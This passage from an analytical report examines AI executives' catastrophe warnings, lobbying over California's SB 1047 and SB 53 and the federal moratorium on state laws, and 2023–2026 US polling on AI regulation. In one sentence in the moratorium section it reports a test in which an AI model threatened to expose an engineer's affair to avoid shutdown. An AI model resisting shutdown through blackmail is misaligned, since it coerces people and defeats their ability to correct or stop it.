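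Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for other campaign and policy organisations, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least persuasive theme, while jobs and children were the most persuasive. Company heads who warn of extinction may thus be using a theme that persuades few people, and conservatives, at least, may also distrust them.

Even so, people can have good reason to believe a speaker they distrust if the speaker is arguing against their own interests. Listeners can ask how likely the speaker would be to give the warning if the danger were real, and how likely if it were not:

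odds after the warning = odds before × P(warning if danger is real) / P(warning if it is not)

In an invented example, a listener sees a 20% chance of serious danger, or odds of 1 to 4. The listener thinks an executive would give a warning 40% of the time if the danger were real but only 10% of the time if it were not, because warnings scare customers and invite regulation. A warning then multiplies the odds by four, to 1 to 1, and raises the listener's estimate to 50%. But if the listener thinks that warnings attract investors and keep out competitors, an executive might give one 40% of the time either way. A warning then leaves the estimate at 20%.

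A speaker's honesty therefore matters less than what the warning costs the speaker. Listeners who think the warnings are good for business, as Kayser-Bril does, should discount them even if they like the speaker. Altman's 2023 call for licences was ambiguous evidence, since licensing would have cost OpenAI little at the time. Giving up revenue because of a danger would be stronger evidence that a company believed in it.

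A warning from a trusted executive might even weaken support for regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that people who trusted companies to develop AI safely were less likely to support regulating it. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a frank warning could make people more worried about AI but also more willing to leave it to the company that warned them. Distrust of companies may increase support for regulation. Participants in Engagious' July groups supported all six policies they heard about, whether or not they feared a catastrophe.

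## 2024 and 2025: company positions on binding rules and the fight over state laws

In 2023 the heads of American AI companies could warn of catastrophe without taking a position on a binding U.S. safety law, because no legislature in the country was close to passing one. That changed in 2024, when California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill by Democratic state senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco.

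### Who lobbied for what on SB 1047

The bill applied to models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ operations, the computing threshold in Biden's executive order. Developers would have had to write plans for preventing catastrophes, hire outside auditors and be able to shut down the models they controlled. The state attorney general could have held them liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

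Altman and Amodei had both signed the extinction statement, but their companies took different positions on the bill in letters dated 21 August 2024. OpenAI (2024) opposed it. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that federal agencies should handle dangers such as biological weapons, and that the bill could drive engineers and companies out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised any provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

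Kwon's case for federal rules was reasonable in principle, since a dangerous model would threaten people in every state. But he named three federal bills that OpenAI supported, and none included the licensing requirement that Altman had recommended to the Senate a year earlier. The bills concerned a safety institute, computing resources for researchers and AI education.

The letter from Anthropic (2024), which Amodei signed, was more favourable. In July the company had offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it, asking him to drop a planned state agency for frontier models and limit penalties to cases where a violation had caused harm or an imminent risk. A committee passed a heavily amended version on 15 August, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40* reported that Wiener had proposed the changes partly in response to Anthropic. Amodei then wrote that the bill's benefits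 "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain.

Amodei expected that people could seriously misuse AI within perhaps one to three years, and doubted that Congress would act in time. His company had nevertheless lobbied to weaken the state's power to step in before harm occurred. He justified this by saying that safety testing was still a research problem, so detailed rules might soon be out of date. He also told the governor that the cost of compliance would be manageable for companies like his, which made it harder for other large developers to claim otherwise.

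Musk, who by then ran a competing AI company, supported the bill. Meta and Google, whose subsidiary DeepMind is led by another signatory of the extinction statement, raised concerns about it. Several Democratic members of Congress from California, including former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, also raised concerns.

### What Californians thought of the bill

Pollsters got very different results because they described the bill differently. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) ran two of the polls in the table. It wrote the questions for the second, *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, with Dean Ball, a researcher who was sceptical of regulating AI. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) is the table's other source. The California Chamber of Commerce publicised its results while campaigning against the bill.

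| Poll (2024) | What respondents read first | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), July | Arguments from both sides | 59% | 20% |
| Rosenblatt, August | Only arguments against | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI and Ball, September | Arguments from both sides | 62% | 25% |

Rosenblatt's question described fines of tens of millions of dollars for small startups that ignored "orders from state bureaucrats". This was misleading, because hardly any small startup could afford to train a model that the bill covered. The September poll is the best guide of the three, because people on opposite sides of the debate agreed on its wording. The University of Southern California also found majority support that month among 1,685 likely voters.

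The September poll also offers some evidence about elite cues. When a question named prominent supporters of the bill, including Musk and Hinton, and prominent opponents, including Pelosi, 48% of respondents sided with the supporters and 33% with the opponents. Among Democrats, 50% sided with the supporters, compared with 68% who backed the bill in the first question. Among Republicans, 47% sided with the supporters, compared with 53% who backed the bill in the first question. Democrats may have been following Pelosi, as Zaller's theory would predict, but the gap may also reflect the different choices the two questions offered.

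### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August, by 41 votes to 9 in the first count. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a company used its model in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based more firmly on evidence.

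Newsom did not dismiss the warnings, writing that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and rejecting the view that there was no problem to solve. He noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, and said he did not want to hold back innovation. He did not mention opinion polls. The warnings had therefore helped put catastrophic risk on the state's policy agenda, but majority support had not been enough to persuade him to sign the bill.

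### Altman and Amodei in 2025

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 to testify before the Commerce Committee. Its Republican chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how harmful it would be to require companies to get government approval for their AI. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman replied, according to Lima-Strong's transcript (2025). In 2023 he had wanted licences only for future systems above a certain level of capability, but he did not say to Cruz whether he still favoured that scheme and opposed only broader ones.

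Earlier in the hearing, Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, had asked whether the federal standards agency needed to set standards for AI. The other three witnesses said yes. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." After Cruz's question, another Democrat asked whether self-regulation was enough. Altman said no, but added that he had grown more afraid of rules going too far "as I've learned more about how the world works".

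He may well have changed his mind, but in both years his position was close to that of the chairman questioning him. Blumenthal later proposed a licensing body, and Cruz wanted as little regulation as possible.

Amodei's best-known warning of 2025 came on 28 May, when he told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He suggested that AI companies might pay the government about 3% of their revenue from each use of a model, and said this was against his own interests. But no legislator was proposing such a tax, so the suggestion cost Anthropic nothing. The warning could also have helped sales, since employers may want a product that can do their staff's work.

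The prediction runs to 2030, but early evidence does not support it. In July 2026, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had not materially raised American unemployment (Fortune, 2026). By then Amodei had softened his message, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*.

### The moratorium on state laws

On 22 May 2025, six days before Amodei's interview appeared, the House of Representatives passed President Trump's budget bill, which included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. This was a form of pre-emption, in which a federal rule overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject, but Congress had no federal AI law ready to replace the state laws.

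The moratorium was a top priority for companies including Microsoft and Meta, and two White House technology advisers supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Senate rules limit budget bills of this kind to fiscal matters, so Cruz rewrote the moratorium to withhold federal broadband money from states that enforced AI laws. Cantwell said this put $42 billion at risk. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, by Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, gives the figure as $500 million.

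Amodei opposed the moratorium in the *New York Times* on 5 June, calling it "far too blunt an instrument". He described a test in which an Anthropic model threatened to expose an engineer's affair to avoid being shut down. The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* reports that he wanted a national standard requiring developers to publish how they tested their models and reduced the risks, and that he accepted it could replace state laws. He therefore objected only to pre-emption without a federal standard.

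On 27 June, seventeen Republican governors (2025) wrote to congressional leaders asking them to remove the moratorium. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, then agreed with Cruz to cut it to five years and exempt some state laws, including laws on children's safety. On 30 June, a coalition of over 130 child safety and consumer protection organizations (2025) objected to the revised text. Cantwell called the text a new shield for technology companies against lawsuits. Blackburn abandoned the deal, and early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Blackburn and Cantwell to remove the moratorium.

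The Senate was less united than the margin suggests. Democrats held 47 seats, so four Republican votes were enough to remove the provision. Once Blackburn changed sides, the remaining supporters had little reason to defend an unpopular measure that was going to lose. Even Cruz voted to remove it.

Lawmakers gave these reasons:

| Who | Stated reasons |
|---|---|
| Blackburn | States must be able to protect "kids, creators, and conservatives" until Congress passes its own protections |
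| Cantwell | States need their consumer protection laws, such as those on robocalls and deepfakes |
| Ed Markey, Democratic senator | Congress should not "sell out our kids and local communities" to enrich technology billionaires |
| Republican governors | States should remain "laboratories of democracy" and keep laws they have already passed |

None of them cited Amodei, human extinction or an opinion poll. Axios (2025) reported that other Republicans were worried about their states' existing AI laws and internet grants. Child safety and federalism, the division of power between Washington and the states, are therefore the best-supported explanations for the vote.

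The governors were defending the power of states to legislate. Blackburn had been willing to suspend some of that power for five years, and in December she proposed a single federal rulebook for AI, according to her office. She seems to have cared more about protecting children and Tennessee's musicians than about which level of government protected them.

Polls may have reassured Republicans that they could safely oppose the moratorium. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) surveyed 1,022 voters and found 59% against it, with Republicans opposed by 50% to 31%. The group also reported 81% agreement that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade", but that wording invited agreement. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* used a more neutral question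 and found 55% opposed, 18% in favour and 27% unsure. Both organisations had campaigned against the moratorium or criticised it. The institute also said Americans had been unaware of the provision when the House passed it, so few voters can have been pressing their senators about it then.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics and other experts to recommend rules for frontier AI. Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, largely on their report, which came out in June 2025. The state Senate had passed an earlier version by 37 votes to none. Newsom signed the final version on 29 September, exactly a year after his veto.

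The law requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns, according to StateScoop. It leaves out SB 1047's rules on shutdowns, audits and liability. Senator Scott Wiener's office said the bill made companies' existing promises legally binding. Anthropic (2025) endorsed it three weeks before the signing. The endorsement is fairly weak evidence that Anthropic is willing to accept costs, because the company was already publishing much of what the law requires.

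SB 53 also casts some doubt on Newsom's reasons for the veto. He had objected to rules that applied only to the largest models, but SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The bigger difference is that SB 53 requires much less of these developers. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2025) called it a "pared-back successor" to a bill that Newsom had vetoed amid industry opposition.

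The role of the warnings is clearer in SB 53 than in the moratorium vote. In its analysis of the bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) traced it to SB 1047 and the catastrophic harms "that many experts have warned of". Newsom cited public safety, public trust and continued innovation as his reasons for signing, according to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). The warnings therefore identified the problem that the law addresses, but industry resistance probably did more to determine how demanding the law is.

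New York followed a similar course. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, a bill by Assembly member Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes. Concern about catastrophe was behind the bill, which required safety plans and incident reports from the largest developers. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, signed it in December, after legislative leaders agreed to bring it closer to SB 53 and reduce the fines. The agreed version gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and creates a state office to oversee them. Hochul said she was building on California's law because the federal government had failed to act.

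### A call for a ban, political money and Trump's order

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was strong public support for building superintelligence and broad scientific agreement that it could be safe. Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak signed, as did Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Susan Rice, who had advised Barack Obama and Joe Biden.

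The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI did not sign the new statement, which made a specific demand. The leaders of three of those companies had signed a 2023 warning about extinction that called for no specific policy. Neither Congress nor any state adopted the new statement's demand, and within weeks Congress was again debating whether to block state AI laws.

Meanwhile, the industry was preparing for the 2026 elections. In August 2025 a group of investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, or political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. The PAC began with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It favoured national rules over state ones, and in November it named Bores, who was running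 for Congress, as its first target. Meta set up its own committees. Two former members of Congress, a Republican and a Democrat, responded by forming a group to support candidates who wanted stronger safeguards.

Such spending could not have affected the moratorium vote in July, but it changed the political risk of later votes. If few voters choose a candidate because of AI policy, a legislator has more to fear from millions of dollars in hostile advertising than from ignoring a popular proposal.

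In November Republican leaders tried to add pre-emption to the annual defence bill. A new poll by the Institute for Family Studies found 57% against this and 19% in favour, much the same as in June. Members of the House opposed the plan in a letter dated 26 November (Rep. Matsui's office, 2025), and Congress left it out of the bill.

Trump instead acted on his own, signing an executive order on 11 December that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. Trump argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies down and help China. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the order's effect depended largely on the courts and Congress. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order.

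The order went against majority opinion in every available poll on pre-emption and against the governors' arguments about states' rights. The child-safety campaigns had more success. In the order, Trump also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI rules but leave state child-safety laws in place.

### Regulatory capture or sincere warning

Critics of the AI companies argue that their leaders' warnings of danger helped the companies shape regulation, which would explain why the same leaders also fought particular rules. In the critics' view, a frightening warning makes some kind of regulation more likely and makes the person who gives it look responsible. Legislators then ask that person what the rules should be, as the Senate asked Altman in 2023, and the company can recommend rules that it could easily meet and that smaller competitors could not.

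Rules with fixed costs can favour large companies. If a licence required a safety team costing $20 million a year, that would be 0.2% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but 40% for one that takes in $50 million. Warnings about dangerous capabilities could also justify limits on open models, which anyone can download and which compete with paid ones. Rules that apply only above a very high threshold of computing power would not cover today's products.

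On this view, the companies opposed SB 1047 because they wanted to design the rules themselves. A weak federal law that overrides stronger state laws would also suit them. The argument can hold even if everyone is sincere. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that laws against Sunday liquor sales had support from both Baptists, who thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally. AI safety rules could likewise attract support from people who fear catastrophe and companies that fear competition, and an executive could have both motives.

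Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, written in late 2024, argues that the heads of large technology companies would have encouraged talk of extinction if it served their companies. But of the leaders at the time, only Musk had explicitly said that AI could end humanity. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of human-level AI, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia compared the technology to a microwave oven. In 2014, Zuckerberg reportedly invited Musk to a meeting to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm.

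Altman and Amodei had also begun to sound more optimistic as their companies grew. If those companies profited from fear, we would expect them to have kept spreading it. SB 1047 would also have been a poor barrier to entry because it exempted small developers.

This reply works well against the idea of an industry-wide conspiracy, but less well against the narrower claim that OpenAI or Anthropic in particular gained from warnings. Apple and Nvidia sell different things and need different rules. A reader's comment on the article quotes a paper on open AI that makes a similar point about Microsoft. Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub argued for exempting open models from regulation, while Microsoft's partner OpenAI argued that the most powerful models should not be open, and Microsoft could benefit from both positions.

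Evidence can separate sincerity from strategy only where the two would lead to different behaviour:

- **Statements from before there was anything to sell.** Altman wrote in February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. This suggests that he did not invent the concern to promote a product.
- **Private statements.** An employee of a leading AI company told Obsolete's author that the founders' concern was usually genuine in private too. The source is anonymous and not neutral, and internal documents would be much better evidence.
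- **Support for costly rules that someone else wrote.** Anthropic's qualified approval of SB 1047 counts somewhat in its favour, and OpenAI's opposition counts against Altman's stated wish for binding rules.
- **Rules that bind large companies and spare small ones.** A company seeking protection from competitors would have little reason to support these.

On this evidence, Altman and Amodei probably believed that AI could be catastrophic. Their policy advice could still be self-interested, because someone who fears AI and thinks their own company is the safest one to build it will tend to favour rules that let that company stay ahead.

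### Public opinion in 2025

Two American pollsters asked the same questions over several years, so their results show whether opinion changed. Pew asked whether people were more concerned or more excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Gallup, in surveys with Bentley University, asked whether AI did more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each.

| Answer | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
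|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew) | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% |
| More harm than good (Gallup) | not asked | not asked | 40% | 31% | 31% |

Concern rose sharply in 2023 and then stayed level. Pew conducted its 2025 survey from 9 to 15 June, within three weeks of Amodei's warning about jobs and days after his article on the moratorium, and found no rise. Gallup's figure fell between 2023 and 2024, perhaps because more people had used AI without being harmed. People can remain uneasy about where AI is heading and still think it has done little damage so far.

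In the spring of 2025, Gallup asked respondents to choose between having rules for AI safety and data security, even if these slowed development, and developing AI as fast as possible. 80% preferred the rules, and 9% preferred the fastest development.

In the academic poll that Eichen and colleagues ran in April 2025, 58% agreed that the government should strictly regulate AI, including 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. The difference between the parties was not statistically significant once the researchers controlled for age, education, ideology and other traits. In the same poll, 56% thought AI would threaten the future of humanity. In a 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61% had agreed with a similar but weaker statement, so there is no sign that this fear had grown.

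Eichen and colleagues noted that the Senate's vote on the moratorium matched public opinion but did not claim that opinion had caused it. Changes in national opinion are unlikely to explain why Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but later signed SB 53, because Americans were about as concerned about AI both times.

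## January to August 2026: what voters said and how wording changed it

Americans' general concern about AI barely changed between 2025 and 2026. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with 50% a year earlier. Another 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% were equally concerned and excited.

Expectations about AI's effects on daily life and jobs got worse. According to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the share of adults who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. The share who expected fewer job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%. Amodei's warning about entry-level jobs came between the two polls, but it is only one possible cause. People's own experience of AI also grew, with the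 share who used it to research topics rising from 37% to 51%.

Demand for regulation held steady through the spring. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), 65% of adults questioned in February and March thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. When the centre asked mostly the same people again in June and July, 68% thought so. The centre compared the answers of the 1,241 people who took part both times and, in its topline results, put the average change between a fall of 0.3 points and a rise of 7.1.

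Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos between the two surveys, and the news evidently had no large effect on this measure. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61% over the same four months, so the panel could detect a real change.

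### Six American pollsters

The main polls found their respondents in different ways. Quinnipiac's interviewers called random telephone numbers, and Annenberg used a probability panel. Fox News (2026) drew names at random from a national file of registered voters. Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026) covers people the firm had matched to commercial voter files, which show who voted in 2024. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) describes surveys by the polling firm Change Research. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording of a June poll that used opt-in web panels.

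| Pollster and 2026 dates | Sample | Sponsor | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change Research, 5–18 February | 1,741 registered voters | Polling firm | How AI will change their lives in five years | 70% expect a somewhat or very different life; of these, 43% expect a negative change and 25% a positive one |
| Annenberg, 17 February–20 March | 1,330 adults | University centre | Whether government regulation of AI so far has been "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount" | 65% too little, 8% too much, 26% about right |
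| Quinnipiac, 19–23 March | 1,397 adults | University | Whether the government "is doing enough to regulate the use of AI, or not" | 74% not enough, 13% enough |
| Change Research, 3–7 April | 2,702 registered voters | Polling firm | Stricter rules, even if the country might lose its AI lead to China | Majority for stricter rules |
| Verasight, published 20 April | 2,840 registered voters | Polling firm | How much the government should regulate AI | 57% significantly, 34% somewhat, 9% minimally |
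| Fox News, 15–18 May | 1,002 registered voters | Broadcaster | "How urgent, if at all, is it for the government to address" AI regulation | 78% extremely or very urgent, 22% not |
| AI Policy Institute, 10–11 June | 1,007 likely voters | Advocacy-linked institute | A bill to require safety tests before release, with arguments from both sides | 71% support, 13% oppose |

### "Too little", "not enough" and "urgent"

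Annenberg and Quinnipiac asked nearly the same question within a few weeks of each other, but their results differ by nine points. The margin of error on that difference is about ±4.8 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The main cause is probably the answer choices. Annenberg let respondents say the government had done about the right amount, and 26% did. Quinnipiac let them say only that it was or wasn't doing enough, and 13% chose "enough". Some people also answer differently by telephone than online.

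Neither question measures how much regulation people want, because the answers also depend on current policy, as in Wlezien's thermostat model. The same limit applies to YouGov's September 2024 finding that 72% of Americans wanted more regulation of the AI industry, cited in Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026).

Verasight's question comes closer to measuring how much regulation voters want. It found that 57% wanted significant regulation and a third wanted some but not a lot. A yes-or-no question would count both groups as supporters, for a total of 91%. Support for significant regulation was 50% among people who did not vote in the 2024 general election, 59% among those who did, and 71% among primary voters. Legislators who worry about primaries may therefore face more demand for regulation than polls of all adults suggest.

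Fox's 78% depends on an unusual scale with no middle option. Voters could call AI regulation extremely urgent, very urgent, not very urgent or not at all urgent. Anyone who thought it somewhat urgent had to choose "very" or "not very", and a middle option would surely have drawn people from both. The share who chose "extremely", 40%, is a safer measure of strong feeling.

Leaving out a middle option had a clear effect in questions about data centres. In February and March, Annenberg let people say they neither supported nor opposed one in their area, and 30% chose that option while 49% were opposed. In March, Quinnipiac reported only support and opposition, and found 65% opposed. It also specified an *AI* data centre, which may have added to the opposition.

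### Innovation, China and named measures

Fox also asked voters whether AI regulation should prioritise "protecting public interests, even if it slows innovation" or "promoting innovation, even if it increases risks to the public". They chose the public interest by 80% to 19%. The innovation option was unattractive because it meant accepting more danger to themselves, and its wording named no specific benefit, such as new medicines.

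The AI Policy Institute asked two questions that set innovation against another goal. In the first, 19% preferred helping American companies develop AI quickly, and 69% preferred government safety review. In the second, 17% preferred giving developers freedom to innovate, and 71% preferred keeping powerful AI away from the country's enemies. Innovation's share was nearly the same in both questions as in Fox's, despite the different wording. The other side's share was lower than in Fox's poll, mainly because the institute offered "not sure" as an answer.

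Opponents of strict rules, including Trump and Cruz, argue that regulation would let China overtake the United States. Change Research put this trade-off to voters in April, and a majority still preferred stricter rules. Republicans were less keen than Democrats, but more of them favoured the rules than opposed them. The firm found much the same in a March 2025 survey, in which most voters also wanted to keep America's lead. As Swartz argues, voters want both safety and the lead, and most put safety first when they have to choose. However, the question described losing the lead only as a possibility, so someone who doubts that safety rules would help China can choose them without feeling that they are giving anything up.

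Support tends to fall as a question moves from a principle to a procedure. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 86% agreed that there should be a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems. That statement mentioned no cost and no mechanism, and its agree-or-disagree format is prone to acquiescence bias. Three other questions described a specific form of checking before release and gave arguments from both sides:

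| Proposal | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Congress requires companies to run safety tests | 71% | 13% |
| The White House creates a formal safety review | 65% | 19% |
| Government experts test models for national security risks | 59% | 23% |

Clear majorities support all three, but "pre-release testing" could mean any of them. An article that reports 71% support among voters should therefore specify that the companies would do the tests.

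A question can also raise support by assuming the disputed point. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, commissioned a poll of 750 Republican voters in May. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll #2605066* (2026), 81% said the federal government should be able to delay a new AI system if national security experts had determined that it posed a serious cyber or biological threat. The question assumed that experts had already determined this, but people disagree about who should decide and how much evidence they would need.

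Support for each policy is much lower when people pick from a list. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) reports a July survey in which 1,000 adults could select any number of seven AI policies. The most popular, a tax on AI companies and data centres to fund a dividend for all Americans, got 39.9%. Only 8.7% wanted policymakers to do nothing.

### The AI Policy Institute's forced choices

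The institute's best-known results come from three questions, each offering two of three options. "No regulation" meant users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity and developers would face no additional rules. "Guardrails" meant mandatory safety and security measures for the most advanced models, including protections against bioweapons and loss of human control. The "ban" covered only systems more powerful than existing ones and would last until research had proved such systems safe.

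| Choice | All voters | Democrats | Republicans | Not sure (all) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% to 8% | 82% to 7% | 77% to 9% | 14% |
| Guardrails or ban | 66% to 21% | 64% to 26% | 69% to 18% | 13% |
| Ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% | 73% to 11% | 56% to 24% | 20% |

Guardrails beat both alternatives, so they would win a series of majority votes among the three. Support for the ban was 63% or 21%, depending on which alternative it was compared with.

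The results do not show exactly how many people would put guardrails first if they saw all three options together. Anyone who would must have chosen guardrails in both of the questions that offered them. At most 66% did so. At least 44% did, because 78% and 66% add up to 144%, and the excess over 100% has to be overlap. (This assumes that everyone answered both questions, as the topline implies.)

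In its report on the poll, the AI Policy Institute wrote that its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached". Many questions in the survey did this, but these three only described the options. The description of guardrails named the disasters they would help prevent and did not mention cost, delay or competition with China.

Voters could not choose several realistic policies: liability for AI companies under ordinary law without new safety rules, disclosure rules like those in California's SB 53, rules for particular uses such as hiring, or slower development without a ban. People who wanted to leave AI to the courts and existing regulators had to choose between new mandates and not holding developers responsible at all.

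The 8% figure for no regulation therefore understates opposition to new mandates. When the institute offered milder alternatives elsewhere in the poll, 22% preferred voluntary safety review to required review, and 24% preferred standards that companies would set and check themselves to government standards. About a fifth to a quarter of likely voters seem to favour light-touch regulation, with a large majority still on the other side.

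The answer options also shaped the institute's result on pre-emption. Half of voters would let states regulate AI until Congress passes a federal law, 20% would let them set their own rules, and 16% would not let them regulate AI at all. The institute added the first two groups and concluded that 70% wanted states to keep some authority. But one could equally add the first and last groups and conclude that 66% would accept an end to state regulation once a federal law existed. The institute did not offer the option of a federal minimum that states could exceed.

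Other polls support the idea that voters dislike pre-emption mainly when nothing replaces the state laws. In a January Morning Consult poll for the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, 57% supported states making their own AI rules and 24% wanted to prohibit them from doing so, according to Axios' *Most Americans are skeptical of Trump's Big Tech ties* (2026). Yet when Annenberg asked which level of government should take the lead, 52% chose the federal government, only 15% chose the states, and the remaining third were unsure.

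### Party and age

The gap between the parties depends on whether a question is about policy or the government's performance. The table shows the share of each party that gave the answer more favourable to regulation.

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government is not doing enough (Quinnipiac) | 88% | 59% | 29 |
| The government has done too little (Annenberg, spring) | 77% | 53% | 24 |
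| AI needs significant regulation (Verasight) | 65% | 54% | 11 |
| The public interest comes before innovation (Fox News) | 83% | 77% | 6 |
| Guardrails are better than no regulation (AI Policy Institute) | 82% | 77% | 5 |
| Companies should have to test before release (AI Policy Institute) | 72% | 72% | 0 |
| Government experts should test before release (AI Policy Institute) | 56% | 65% | −9 |

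With Trump in office, a question about what "the government" has done is partly a question about him. Democrats are more willing to say that his administration has failed, and some Republicans are reluctant to say so. Distrust of Trump's officials could also be one reason why, in the last two rows, Democrats' support was 16 points lower when federal experts would do the testing than when companies would.

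The AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) are based on 362 Democrats and 339 Republicans. Given the poll's design effect, sampling error could plausibly explain a gap between the parties of less than about ten points. The small gaps in the table could therefore be zero or a little larger than shown.

Partisan divisions over AI were still weaker than on most subjects; in Zaller's terms, voters had few partisan cues to follow. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better job than Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, and 24% of respondents expected no difference between the two, more than in any other area.

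Age differences are less consistent. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. Fox also found older voters more likely to call regulation urgent. But in Annenberg's summer survey, 47% of adults under 30 expected AI's effect on the country to be negative, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Quinnipiac found similar levels of concern in every generation except the oldest, which was slightly less concerned. Older people may want more caution without expecting worse results, but the inconsistency may also arise because the polls drew their young respondents from very different sources.

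### Trust in government, companies and AI itself

Many Americans want the government to regulate AI but doubt that it will do so well. In a May survey of 2,064 adults, two-thirds thought government policy would probably or certainly not ensure that AI is used appropriately, according to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026). Republicans were roughly split, while most Democrats and independents were doubtful.

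They trust the companies even less. Quinnipiac asked whether the people or organisations leading AI development represented respondents' interests. Only 5% said yes, 47% no, and 46% did not know enough to say. Among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, 64% said no. Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* (2026) reports a July poll in which fewer than one in five trusted large technology companies to manage AI. These questions did not name Altman or Amodei, so they do not show how voters would judge a warning from either, but they do suggest that a company head starts with little goodwill.

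Despite this distrust, many people still assign responsibility to the companies. In Verasight's April survey, 43% said that AI companies should be primarily responsible for AI's safety, ahead of government (28%) and an independent body (26%). In Fox's poll, 54% said the technology industry should have a great deal of responsibility for regulating AI, and 51% said the same of the federal government. But people can hold companies responsible for safety without wanting them to write the rules. When the AI Policy Institute asked specifically who should set standards and check compliance, 62% chose the government and 24% the companies.

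Heavy users of AI, whom Annenberg defined as people who had used it many times or almost every day in the past month, were more optimistic than others. In the summer survey, 29% of them expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 40% of light users and 54% of non-users. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for party, age, education and other traits. Once they accounted for use, having heard more about AI did not predict a more favourable view of it.

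Even so, 63% of heavy users said the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 70% of light users and 71% of non-users. Heavy users also opposed local data centres as much as light users did. Heavy users therefore had a better opinion of AI but were only slightly less likely to want more regulation. Heavy use may not cause either difference, since people who already like AI have more reason to use it.

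### Who paid for the poll

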